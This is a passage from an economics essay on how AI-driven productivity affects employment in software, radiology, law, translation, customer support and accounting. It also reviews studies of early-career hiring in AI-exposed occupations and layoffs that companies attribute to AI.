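| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to check the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor replacement for the people who handle it afterward. In their model, ten times as much code raises output at the next stage by only 59 percent, and a thousand times as much raises it no further. If code became free and unlimited but AI helped with nothing else, releases would rise by about 9 percent. Releases actually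 rose by 30 percent, probably because the newer agents also help with later stages.

He and colleagues saw the same bottleneck in code review. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The need for review therefore protects programmers' jobs only as long as companies want people to do it. Faulty changes weren't reversed more often, although some problems could take longer to appear.

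### Software: few new users in the app stores

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years and began to recover. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat on the iPhone and Android and kept falling for Chrome.

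Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or people haven't found them yet. They go too far when they conclude that the new apps aren't serving people with unusual needs. They reason that a growing share of new apps find almost no users. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. But if the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while that share rose, the number with at least ten ratings would still go up from 8,400 to 11,200. More apps would be finding a small audience even though the total audience hadn't grown.

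The flat totals don't show that demand for software is inelastic, either. Many apps were already free, so cheaper programming couldn't lower their price, and phone users have limited time for them. Demand for consumer apps may well be near satiation. But app store data miss small firms that could use a custom program and never commission one. Suppose a clerk's weekly report costs a company $10,000 a year, and a program to produce it costs $50,000. The company might stick with the clerk's report at that price, but it would buy the program at $15,000. Demirer and colleagues' marketplace data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the latent demand should be.

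That demand might also take time to appear. In the interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel suggested that companies could lay off programmers now and discover only later what they would do with far more software.

### Software: the number of programmers

The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. That is about 1.4 percent more than the Bureau's 2024 figure of 1,693,800, as given in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The Bureau now projects 10 percent growth between 2025 and 2035, down from its earlier projection of 16 percent between 2024 and 2034. Its new forecast for 2035 is about 69,000 developers below its old one for 2034. The Bureau expects the growth to come from AI products, internet-connected devices and spending on security, and doesn't mention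 lower prices bringing in new customers.

US job postings for software developers have partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that they rose almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. The timing fits the idea that cheaper code increases demand for programmers, but Indeed Hiring Lab cautions that the timing doesn't prove this. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the increase, and at least some of them probably involved building AI products, which companies would want even if programming hadn't become cheaper.

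Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings, which Indeed Hiring Lab treats as a sign that employers favor experience. But they already made up 69 percent of postings in early 2026, so the recent growth barely changed the mix, and any large shift away from beginners happened earlier.

The recovery may be over. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based partly on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. Demand for product managers, who decide what a product should do, was holding up better. That would make sense if writing code has become easy and the constraint is now choosing what to build.

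### Radiology

The US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, according to Imas and his co-author. Most help recognize patterns in scans, so Imas expects radiologists to spend more time on difficult cases and on talking to patients. Arachne writes that employment in radiology has grown since GPT-3, an early large language model, and quotes Jack Karsten of Georgetown University, who thinks AI is raising demand for radiologists' services. But an aging population needs more scans anyway, so cheaper scan reading may not have caused the growth.

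Lower costs raise demand for medical scans less than usual, because patients rarely pay the full price and don't decide which scan to have. Suppose an insurer pays $400 for a scan, including $60 for the radiologist who reads it, and the patient pays a fixed fee of $50. If AI halves the cost of reading and the radiologist's employer passes on the saving, the insurer pays 7.5 percent less. The patient still pays $50, and the doctor who orders the scan pays nothing. The saving gives none of the three much reason to want more scans.

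The number of scans could also rise if an insurer stopped requiring prior approval, or if a health service started screening a younger age group because it can now read the images. Such decisions can raise the number of scans a great deal at once, or not at all, so a price elasticity describes them poorly.

Waiting lists are a more direct source of extra work, but they can postpone job losses without preventing them. Suppose doctors at a hospital order 100 scans a day and its radiologists can read 95, so that after 200 days 1,000 patients are waiting for results. If AI lets the radiologists read 15 percent more, they can handle about 109 a day and clear the backlog in under four months. During that time the hospital needs every radiologist. Afterward, it needs about 8 percent fewer hours of reading unless doctors order more scans, which they might do because a scan is more useful when the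 result comes back the same day.

### Law

Many people and small firms go without a lawyer, but some of them would buy legal help only at prices too low to pay for much of a lawyer's time.

Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and takes five hours to review a contract, so a review costs $1,000. A shop won't pay that to check a $5,000 order, but might pay $50, which buys 15 minutes at the same rate. If AI does the rest of the work, the lawyer needs 20 customers at $50 to fill the five hours one review used to take. There may be 20 such shops for every current client, but unmet demand has to be that large to keep the same number of lawyers busy.

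AI can also uncover legal claims that nobody would otherwise have brought. Arachne gives the example of Justpoint, which uses AI to search medical studies, safety reports and patient records for signs that products have harmed people. It has set up its own law firm to represent those people. Each lawsuit makes work for lawyers on both sides, because the company being sued has to respond. Lawyers may therefore create demand for each other even if clients gain little from the extra work.

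Paperwork can grow in the same way. A reader commenting on Arachne's essay points to the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road tunnel in England, which needed 360,000 pages of documents, costing £267 million, to get permission to start. The reader expects that if AI makes these documents far cheaper, planners will produce far more of them. That is plausible, since opponents could also submit longer objections, which planners would have to answer. But if AI both writes and reads the documents, more pages might not mean more work for lawyers.

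Court capacity limits how much demand for lawyers in court can grow. For example, a judge might hear 25 eviction cases in a six-hour day. If a case takes 30 minutes when the tenant has a lawyer and five when it is undefended, five defended cases and 20 undefended ones fill about four hours. If lower fees let 15 tenants hire lawyers, the same list takes more than eight hours, and the court has to postpone cases, hire more judges or hold shorter hearings. Legal advice that never reaches a court, such as a review of a lease, doesn't face this limit, so demand for it could grow faster.

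There is no good measurement of how much more legal work clients buy when it gets cheaper, and the popularity of A&O Shearman's contract tool does not provide one.

### Translation

Cheap machine translation has led people to translate an enormous amount of text that they wouldn't have paid a translator for. A small hotel that never paid for a Finnish version of its website can now get one for almost nothing. But the owner doesn't need a translator to produce it, so the extra translation creates no work for translators.

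Translators get work when a customer wants a person to check a machine translation, which the trade calls post-editing. If a translator who used to handle 2,500 words a day can correct 7,500, customers have to buy three times as many words as before to keep every translator employed. They are more likely to pay to have a drug leaflet checked than a hotel's breakfast menu.

The number of American interpreters and translators fell 5.6 percent from 2023 to 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 in 2023, according to Slator, a news site that covers the language industry. The figure was about 75,300 in 2024, according to Maryland ODHH, the state's office for deaf and hard-of-hearing residents, and 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*. Arachne counts translation among the fields where employment has risen since GPT-3, which may be true from 2020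 onward but isn't true of these two years.

Nearly the whole loss was among the self-employed, whose clients can stop sending them documents without dismissing anyone. They made up 32 percent of the occupation in 2023 and 28 percent in 2025, so their number fell from about 25,000 to about 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at roughly 53,200. The exact split is uncertain because the shares are rounded and the Bureau may revise its methods between editions. Still, the concentration of losses among freelancers fits what happened to content writing on Upwork.

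The total probably understates the fall among people who translate written text, because it also counts interpreters, who work with speech and sign language. The Bureau expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to grow as more deaf people use video relay services, which put an interpreter on the line during a call. It projects 2 percent growth for the whole occupation by 2035, reasoning that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases, though that becomes harder to defend for routine documents each year.

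### Customer support

People contact customer support when something has gone wrong or they can't find an answer. They rarely pay for the call, so automation can't lower the price they face. It can shorten the wait, though, and some people who would have given up may then get in touch. A company might also answer questions all night once that costs little. The number of contacts can therefore rise, but AI will probably handle most of the new ones, since they tend to be simple questions that weren't worth a long wait.

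American employers had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8 percent, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in the Daily Herald. The Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives* puts the occupation at 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 and projects a loss of 141,800 by 2035, so nearly as many jobs disappeared in one year as the Bureau expects to disappear in ten. The projection looks optimistic, though the two figures come from different data sets and a single year can mislead.

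Besides AI, the Bureau names self-service systems, social media and mobile apps as causes, since they let customers track a parcel or change a booking without speaking to anybody. It expects companies to keep people for complicated requests, such as refunds, and to use good human service to stand out from competitors.

A Gartner survey that Arachne cites seems more encouraging. Only 20 percent of customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI, while 55 percent reported stable staffing and more customers to serve. But the survey is compatible with the job losses, because if one employer in five cut its support staff by 24 percent and the rest changed nothing, employment would fall by 4.8 percent. And if a firm serves more customers with the same staff, output per worker has risen, and the firm has so far needed all of the extra output.

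The research firm Forrester reports that customer service postings are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level and that pay growth has stalled since May 2025. Software postings are further below theirs, at 27.5 percent, yet the number of developers rose while the number of support workers fell. Employers can keep advertising for replacements while the workforce shrinks, as with bank tellers.

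### Tax preparation and bookkeeping

The number of tax returns depends more on the law than on price, which supports Wren's view that tax preparation is a bounded market. Demand for tax preparers can still grow, because some people who do their own returns might pay someone else if the fee dropped.

That growth is limited. Suppose half of a town's 10,000 households pay a tax preparer. If the fee fell far enough that every household hired one, preparers would have twice as many returns to do. Once AI lets each preparer do more than twice as many, some must lose their jobs, however much cheaper the service gets. AI could also make it easier for households to file without help, which would reduce the number of customers.

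Bookkeeping has a similar limit. A shop with 300 transactions a month won't make more of them just because recording them is cheap. Its owner may want the accounts every week instead of every month, much as the tile shop ordered smaller loads more often, but the clerk would still record the same 300 transactions.

Firms in these fields hope to use the time they save to sell new services. Arachne quotes Thomson Reuters Institute research on tax firms that plan to offer more detailed forecasts and compare the tax consequences of different decisions. A business that files once a year could use that kind of advice every month. Such advice is a plausible source of new demand for accountants, but less so for bookkeeping clerks, and the firms' plans don't show that clients will buy it. Hiring also seems to be at an early stage of change, since only 6 percent of accounting job postings mentioned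 AI when Indeed Hiring Lab examined them.

### What nobody has measured

In the interview with Patel, Imas said that "we don't have data on consumer demand elasticities," which forecasts about AI depend on, and he called for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to collect it. His claim is too broad, since economists have estimated elasticities for freight, and Bessen did so for cotton, steel and cars. But it is fair for the white-collar services discussed here, because none of the figures above is a measured price elasticity. Even Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 describes how easily software firms can replace people with more code, not how customers respond to price.

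Estimates of these elasticities are usually inferred from employment, and the inference is fragile. For example, if labor is 60 percent of the cost of support and companies passed on all their savings, applying the break-even formula to the 4.8 percent fall in customer service jobs gives very different elasticities depending on how much productivity rose.

| Rise in output per support worker | Elasticity that would explain a 4.8 percent job loss |
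|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.07 |
| 10 percent | 0.87 |
| 20 percent | 1.27 |

The same job loss is consistent with both elastic demand and demand that barely responds to price. Telling them apart requires a good measure of productivity, and growth in the number of customers would also change the figures.

It wouldn't be difficult to measure directly how demand responds to price. A legal website could offer a lease review at $200 to half its visitors, chosen at random, and at $100 to the other half. If 10 in every 1,000 visitors bought it at the higher price and 25 at the lower one, the elasticity would be about 1.3. Lawyers could still lose work at that elasticity. If their pay is 60 percent of the cost and the whole price cut comes from saving their time, each review has to take five sixths less of their time. Selling two and a half times as many reviews would then provide only about 42 percent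 of the original hours.

Imas also wants economists to measure how much extra people would pay to have a person involved. Researchers could ask patients to choose between a diagnosis that AI produces and delivers alone and a more expensive one that a doctor explains. In one of his experiments, people paid real money for art prints and valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. They valued the human-made print much less when there were 500 copies. If many patients and legal clients similarly value having a person advise them, jobs could survive even where AI does the technical work well. Imas doesn't have that data yet, and how people value unique artworks may not predict how they value services such as tax preparation.

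### Sorting the occupations

The term "white-collar" describes where people work, so it is a poor guide to demand from their customers. That demand depends much more on what limits the quantity people buy, which differs from one kind of office work to another.

| Kind of work | What limits the quantity | Where more buyers could come from | What could keep jobs from growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom software | Whether a program is worth its cost | Firms with tasks they still do by hand | AI takes over review and design too |
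| Consumer apps | Users' time and attention | People with unusual needs | Most new apps find few users |
| Legal advice | Cost | People and small firms who go without | Low prices pay for little of a lawyer's time |
| Lawsuits | Cost and court time | Claims nobody brings today | Courts can't hear many more cases |
| Radiology | Doctors' orders and insurers' rules | Waiting lists and wider screening | The backlog runs out |
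| Translation | Cost | Text nobody translates today | Most new text needs no translator |
| Customer support | Customers' problems | People who gave up waiting | AI answers the extra questions |
| Tax returns and bookkeeping | The law and the number of transactions | People who do their own | Everyone already files |

The case for elastic demand is strongest for custom software and legal advice, though the evidence for both is indirect. Translation also has plenty of latent demand, but machines meet most of it alone, so translators benefit little. Demand for tax returns, bookkeeping and much of customer support looks less elastic, closer to demand for freight.

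Customer support is only one of these occupations, and it has about five times as many workers as the 539,000 long-haul truck drivers in Taylor and Waschik's estimate. It also lost about 130,000 jobs in a year when driverless trucks had replaced almost nobody. If limited demand makes an occupation vulnerable, many more office workers than long-haul drivers are exposed, and automation reached the office workers first.

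## What has happened to white-collar employment since AI spread

Any one occupation can grow or shrink for reasons specific to it, as translators, support workers and programmers have since 2022. Several groups of economists have therefore compared hundreds of occupations to see whether employment has grown more slowly in those where AI can do more of the work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

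The most detailed comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models.

From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022 instead of 89, so the shortfall was 19 percent. In July 2025 it was 15 percent.

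Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group.

The 19 percent gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. Young people left jobs less often than before, and the rate at which they left fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

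How people use AI in an occupation also matters. Anthropic publishes data on what people ask its AI model, Claude, to do, and separates requests that hand over a task from those in which the person and Claude work on it together. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Working together had no measurable link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. This fits the idea that workers benefit only while the job still needs them. But Claude sorted the requests, and its users may not be typical of people in their occupations.

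### Whether the gap appears in other American data

ADP's sample has too many large firms and manufacturers to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared its data for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the group most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group. In the survey, the difference was 2 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

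The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the ADP data show a gap of 7 points but the exposed jobs grew 25 points faster in the survey. Schools, hospitals and public agencies may have hired young office workers whom companies no longer wanted, but changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. The similar results for office-based industries matter more for judging white-collar work.

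Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records of hiring by age and industry. Hiring of early-career workers dropped suddenly around ChatGPT's release, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. The drop came a little too soon for AI to be the whole cause, since few companies could have given a chatbot much work in its first few months. Either employers held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else changed in late 2022.

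A third approach compares firms instead of occupations. According to AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum studied 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, adopters sharply slowed junior hiring, while the number of senior staff they employed kept growing. A company that advertises for AI specialists may be reorganizing in other ways too, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

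### France, Canada and Denmark

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls the net effect of AI on jobs uncertain. It reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers that could be linked to AI, and notes that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT. But it concludes that studies can't yet measure the total effect, because the technology is recent and firms have adopted it only modestly.

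Canadian evidence doesn't point clearly to AI either. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs that AI could largely take over and in jobs where it is more likely to assist. Growth was weaker for young workers, but the study doesn't establish whether the cause was AI, the adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. A second Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026 and reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is hard to explain if AI was the main cause.

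The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 in jobs highly exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. The main reason is that unemployed people from those jobs take longer to find work. Workers have lost or left exposed and less exposed jobs at about the same rate. Measuring from 2019 mixes the effects of AI with those of the pandemic.

The best-known study to find no effect was published in 2025 by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who didn't. Any effect on pay or hours was smaller than 1 percent, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also report in their review.

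Users saved only about 3 percent of their working time, which makes that result less surprising. Even if customers had bought nothing extra, the saving could have eliminated at most about 3 percent of the jobs. The study covers roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before companies had AI agents that could finish an assignment alone, so it is weak evidence about 2026, though it is good evidence that early chatbots changed little in Denmark.

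### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies themselves attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month. American employers hire about 5 million people a month, so the whole total is less than one working day's hiring. About 1,200 of the layoffs came in October 2026, far below the average, although AI systems had become much more capable by then.

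Companies have reasons to blame AI for a layoff whether or not AI caused it. According to Fortune (2025), investors used to reward layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring and sell the shares of companies whose sales were falling. Replacing people with software sounds like strategic restructuring. Investors may now doubt such explanations, because Goldman's analysts found that the shares of companies giving them in 2025 fell anyway.

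DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A company might also dismiss people to pay for AI equipment, and the count of AI-related redundancies would include them even though no machine had taken over their work.

The layoff count also leaves out most of the ways AI could reduce employment, such as a company not replacing an accountant who retires. An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo concludes that adjustment to AI has come mainly through changes in hiring, with little displacement of existing workers.

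Goldman offsets its total with 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centers, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The net figure is a poor measure of how white-collar workers are faring, because a marketing assistant can't easily become an electrician and the construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

### What else could have produced the gap

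Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs, and they test several other explanations. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth after they adjust for each explanation.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
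|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that stop expanding hire fewer beginners. But the occupations hurt most by rising rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so adjusting for rates leaves the gap unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

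The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, when rates mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative job losses through the middle of 2025.

Another explanation is that companies hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so reversing that gain would explain about 13 of those points and leave about 17 unexplained. The gap also looks much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, where the overhiring is supposed to have been worst.

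Remote work could matter because beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and training them costs more when those colleagues are at home. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) cites research finding that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only slightly in the ADP data, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it explained much more of the gap.

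The hardest explanation to rule out is a change in the supply of graduates. A smaller or less well prepared group could produce this pattern. Many of these graduates studied remotely during the pandemic, and employers might find them less useful. An increase in the number of graduates would not produce it, since more applicants would push down starting pay and fill more jobs.

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment has fallen overall, and exposure to AI makes little difference. This weakens the case that AI is to blame for the shortage of graduate jobs.

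But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Among occupations with few graduates, exposed ones have also lost jobs, while the least exposed have gained them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Which end is closer to the true effect depends on whether occupations with many graduates were vulnerable to AI or to something else that affected graduates.

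A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt beginners most, because they all need to be hired, unlike other workers. It could hit exposed jobs harder, since many of them require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later, when other workers of that age have already been employed for a few years. In Canada, CSLS's *The Weakest Link* finds that a slowing economy is clearly part of the reason the job market for young people has worsened. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. But it also finds that older workers gained jobs in AI-related fields while younger ones struggled to get them, which a weak economy alone doesn't obviously explain.

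### Does demand explain which jobs shrank?

None of these studies tests the argument about demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment depending on how elastic demand is, but they don't sort occupations by elasticity. They do compare handing tasks over to AI with working alongside it, which tests the other half of the argument, whether the job still needs a person.

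A direct test would sort occupations by both exposure to AI and elasticity of demand. If the demand argument is right, exposed occupations should hold up better where demand is elastic than where it is inelastic. The figures in this table are invented.

| Change in employment over three years | Elastic demand | Inelastic demand |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | −1% | −9% |
| Low exposure | +4% | +2% |
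| Difference | −5 points | −11 points |

In this example, exposure lowers employment by 5 points where demand is elastic and 11 where it isn't, so elastic demand reduced the loss by 6 points. The comparison includes low-exposure occupations because elastic demand can affect employment for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, customers who buy much more when prices fall may also cut back sharply in a recession. The second row shows how much of the change would have happened without AI.

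Economists would have to estimate the elasticities from data that predate the spread of AI, ideally from price changes unrelated to AI, such as those caused by a new tax. Inferring them from recent employment would be circular. Economists would also need to know how much each occupation's productivity had risen, or they could mistake an occupation that was slow to adopt AI for one with elastic demand.

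Anyone testing the demand argument would also have to check whether prices fell, because if prices stay the same, customers have no new reason to buy more, however elastic their demand. There is some reason to doubt that prices will fall. Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the French central bank, in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly.

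One reason prices may not move is that French firms use AI mainly in support functions. If the accounts department makes up 3 percent of a furniture maker's costs, and AI makes its staff 10 percent more productive, the firm could cut the price of a table by about 0.3 percent. With a price elasticity of two, it would sell 0.6 percent more tables but need about 9 percent less accounting work. The elasticity would have to be about 33 for the amount of accounting work to stay the same. Demand for accounting here depends on demand for tables, much as demand for truck drivers depends on demand for the goods they haul.

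The outcome then depends on whether managers want more accounting, such as a weekly forecast for every product, once it is cheap. An accountant at an accounting firm is in a better position, because the firm sells accounting and pay is a large part of its costs. The two accountants have the same exposure score, so a good test would have to separate them by industry.

Using employer surveys, the Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. That could mean AI brings in customers, or that growing firms can afford more AI.

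### Why beginners lose out first

Companies can hire far fewer beginners without becoming noticeably smaller. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people and normally replaces the 100 who leave each year with 60 experienced workers and 40 beginners. Then it adopts AI. In the first case below, AI saves 3 percent of the work and sales don't grow. In the second, extra sales keep everyone busy, but the firm now prefers to hire experienced workers.

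| | Before AI | Sales stay flat | Sales grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experienced workers hired | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Beginners hired | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Staff at the end of the year | 1,000 | 970 | 1,000 |

Hiring of beginners falls by 75 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, while total staff falls by 3 percent or not at all. The ADP data show the same pattern on a larger scale. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Losing 11 percent of the young workers in those two groups lowers total employment by about 0.6 percent, which is easy to miss in a sample that grew by 6 percent.

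Beginners are the obvious workers to cut because AI is best at written, standardized knowledge, which is most of what they bring to a job. Experienced workers also know things nobody has written down, such as which client will object to a clause. In the ADP data, employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on unwritten knowledge, even after adjusting for education.

Training beginners also becomes a worse investment. Suppose a firm pays a beginner $60,000 a year, and for two years the beginner does work worth $45,000 a year. The firm loses $30,000 and expects to recover it once the beginner is skilled. If AI can do two thirds of that early work for almost nothing, the beginner adds only $15,000 a year and the loss grows to $90,000. A competitor that trained nobody has no such loss to recover, so it can offer the worker more money in the third year. Each firm would rather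 hire people someone else has trained, and if enough do, experienced workers will eventually become scarce.

Employers seem to be holding back from hiring young people into exposed jobs. If young people were instead avoiding these jobs, as some seem to be doing in trucking, employers would have to pay newcomers more, but starting pay for young hires shows no obvious relationship with exposure. Pay adjusts slowly, though, so it may not yet reflect a shortage of applicants.

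### What this means for white-collar safety

So far, white-collar workers who already have a job have mostly kept it, and the losses have fallen on people trying to get their first one. The reverse happened with telephone operators, where existing operators lost most and later generations of women found other work. Many of today's beginners have not found other work, since growth in less exposed jobs didn't fully make up for the losses. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older age group grew.

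If Taylor and Waschik's model is right, driverless trucks would also hurt newcomers most, because carriers would stop hiring long before they laid anyone off. Stable total employment in office work is therefore not evidence that office workers are safer than drivers. In both occupations, the early losses would fall on people who are never hired and so aren't counted in layoffs, and these losses have already begun in office work.

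Experienced office workers may be less secure than the employment totals suggest. In November, Goldman expected employers to keep hiring and dismissing few people for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). But companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A firm that could already manage with 5 percent fewer people may keep them while business is good, then cut 10 percent in a recession that would otherwise have led it to cut 5 percent, and not hire them back.

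Experience would help less at that point. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and older are hurt most, and that finding another job takes about five weeks longer.
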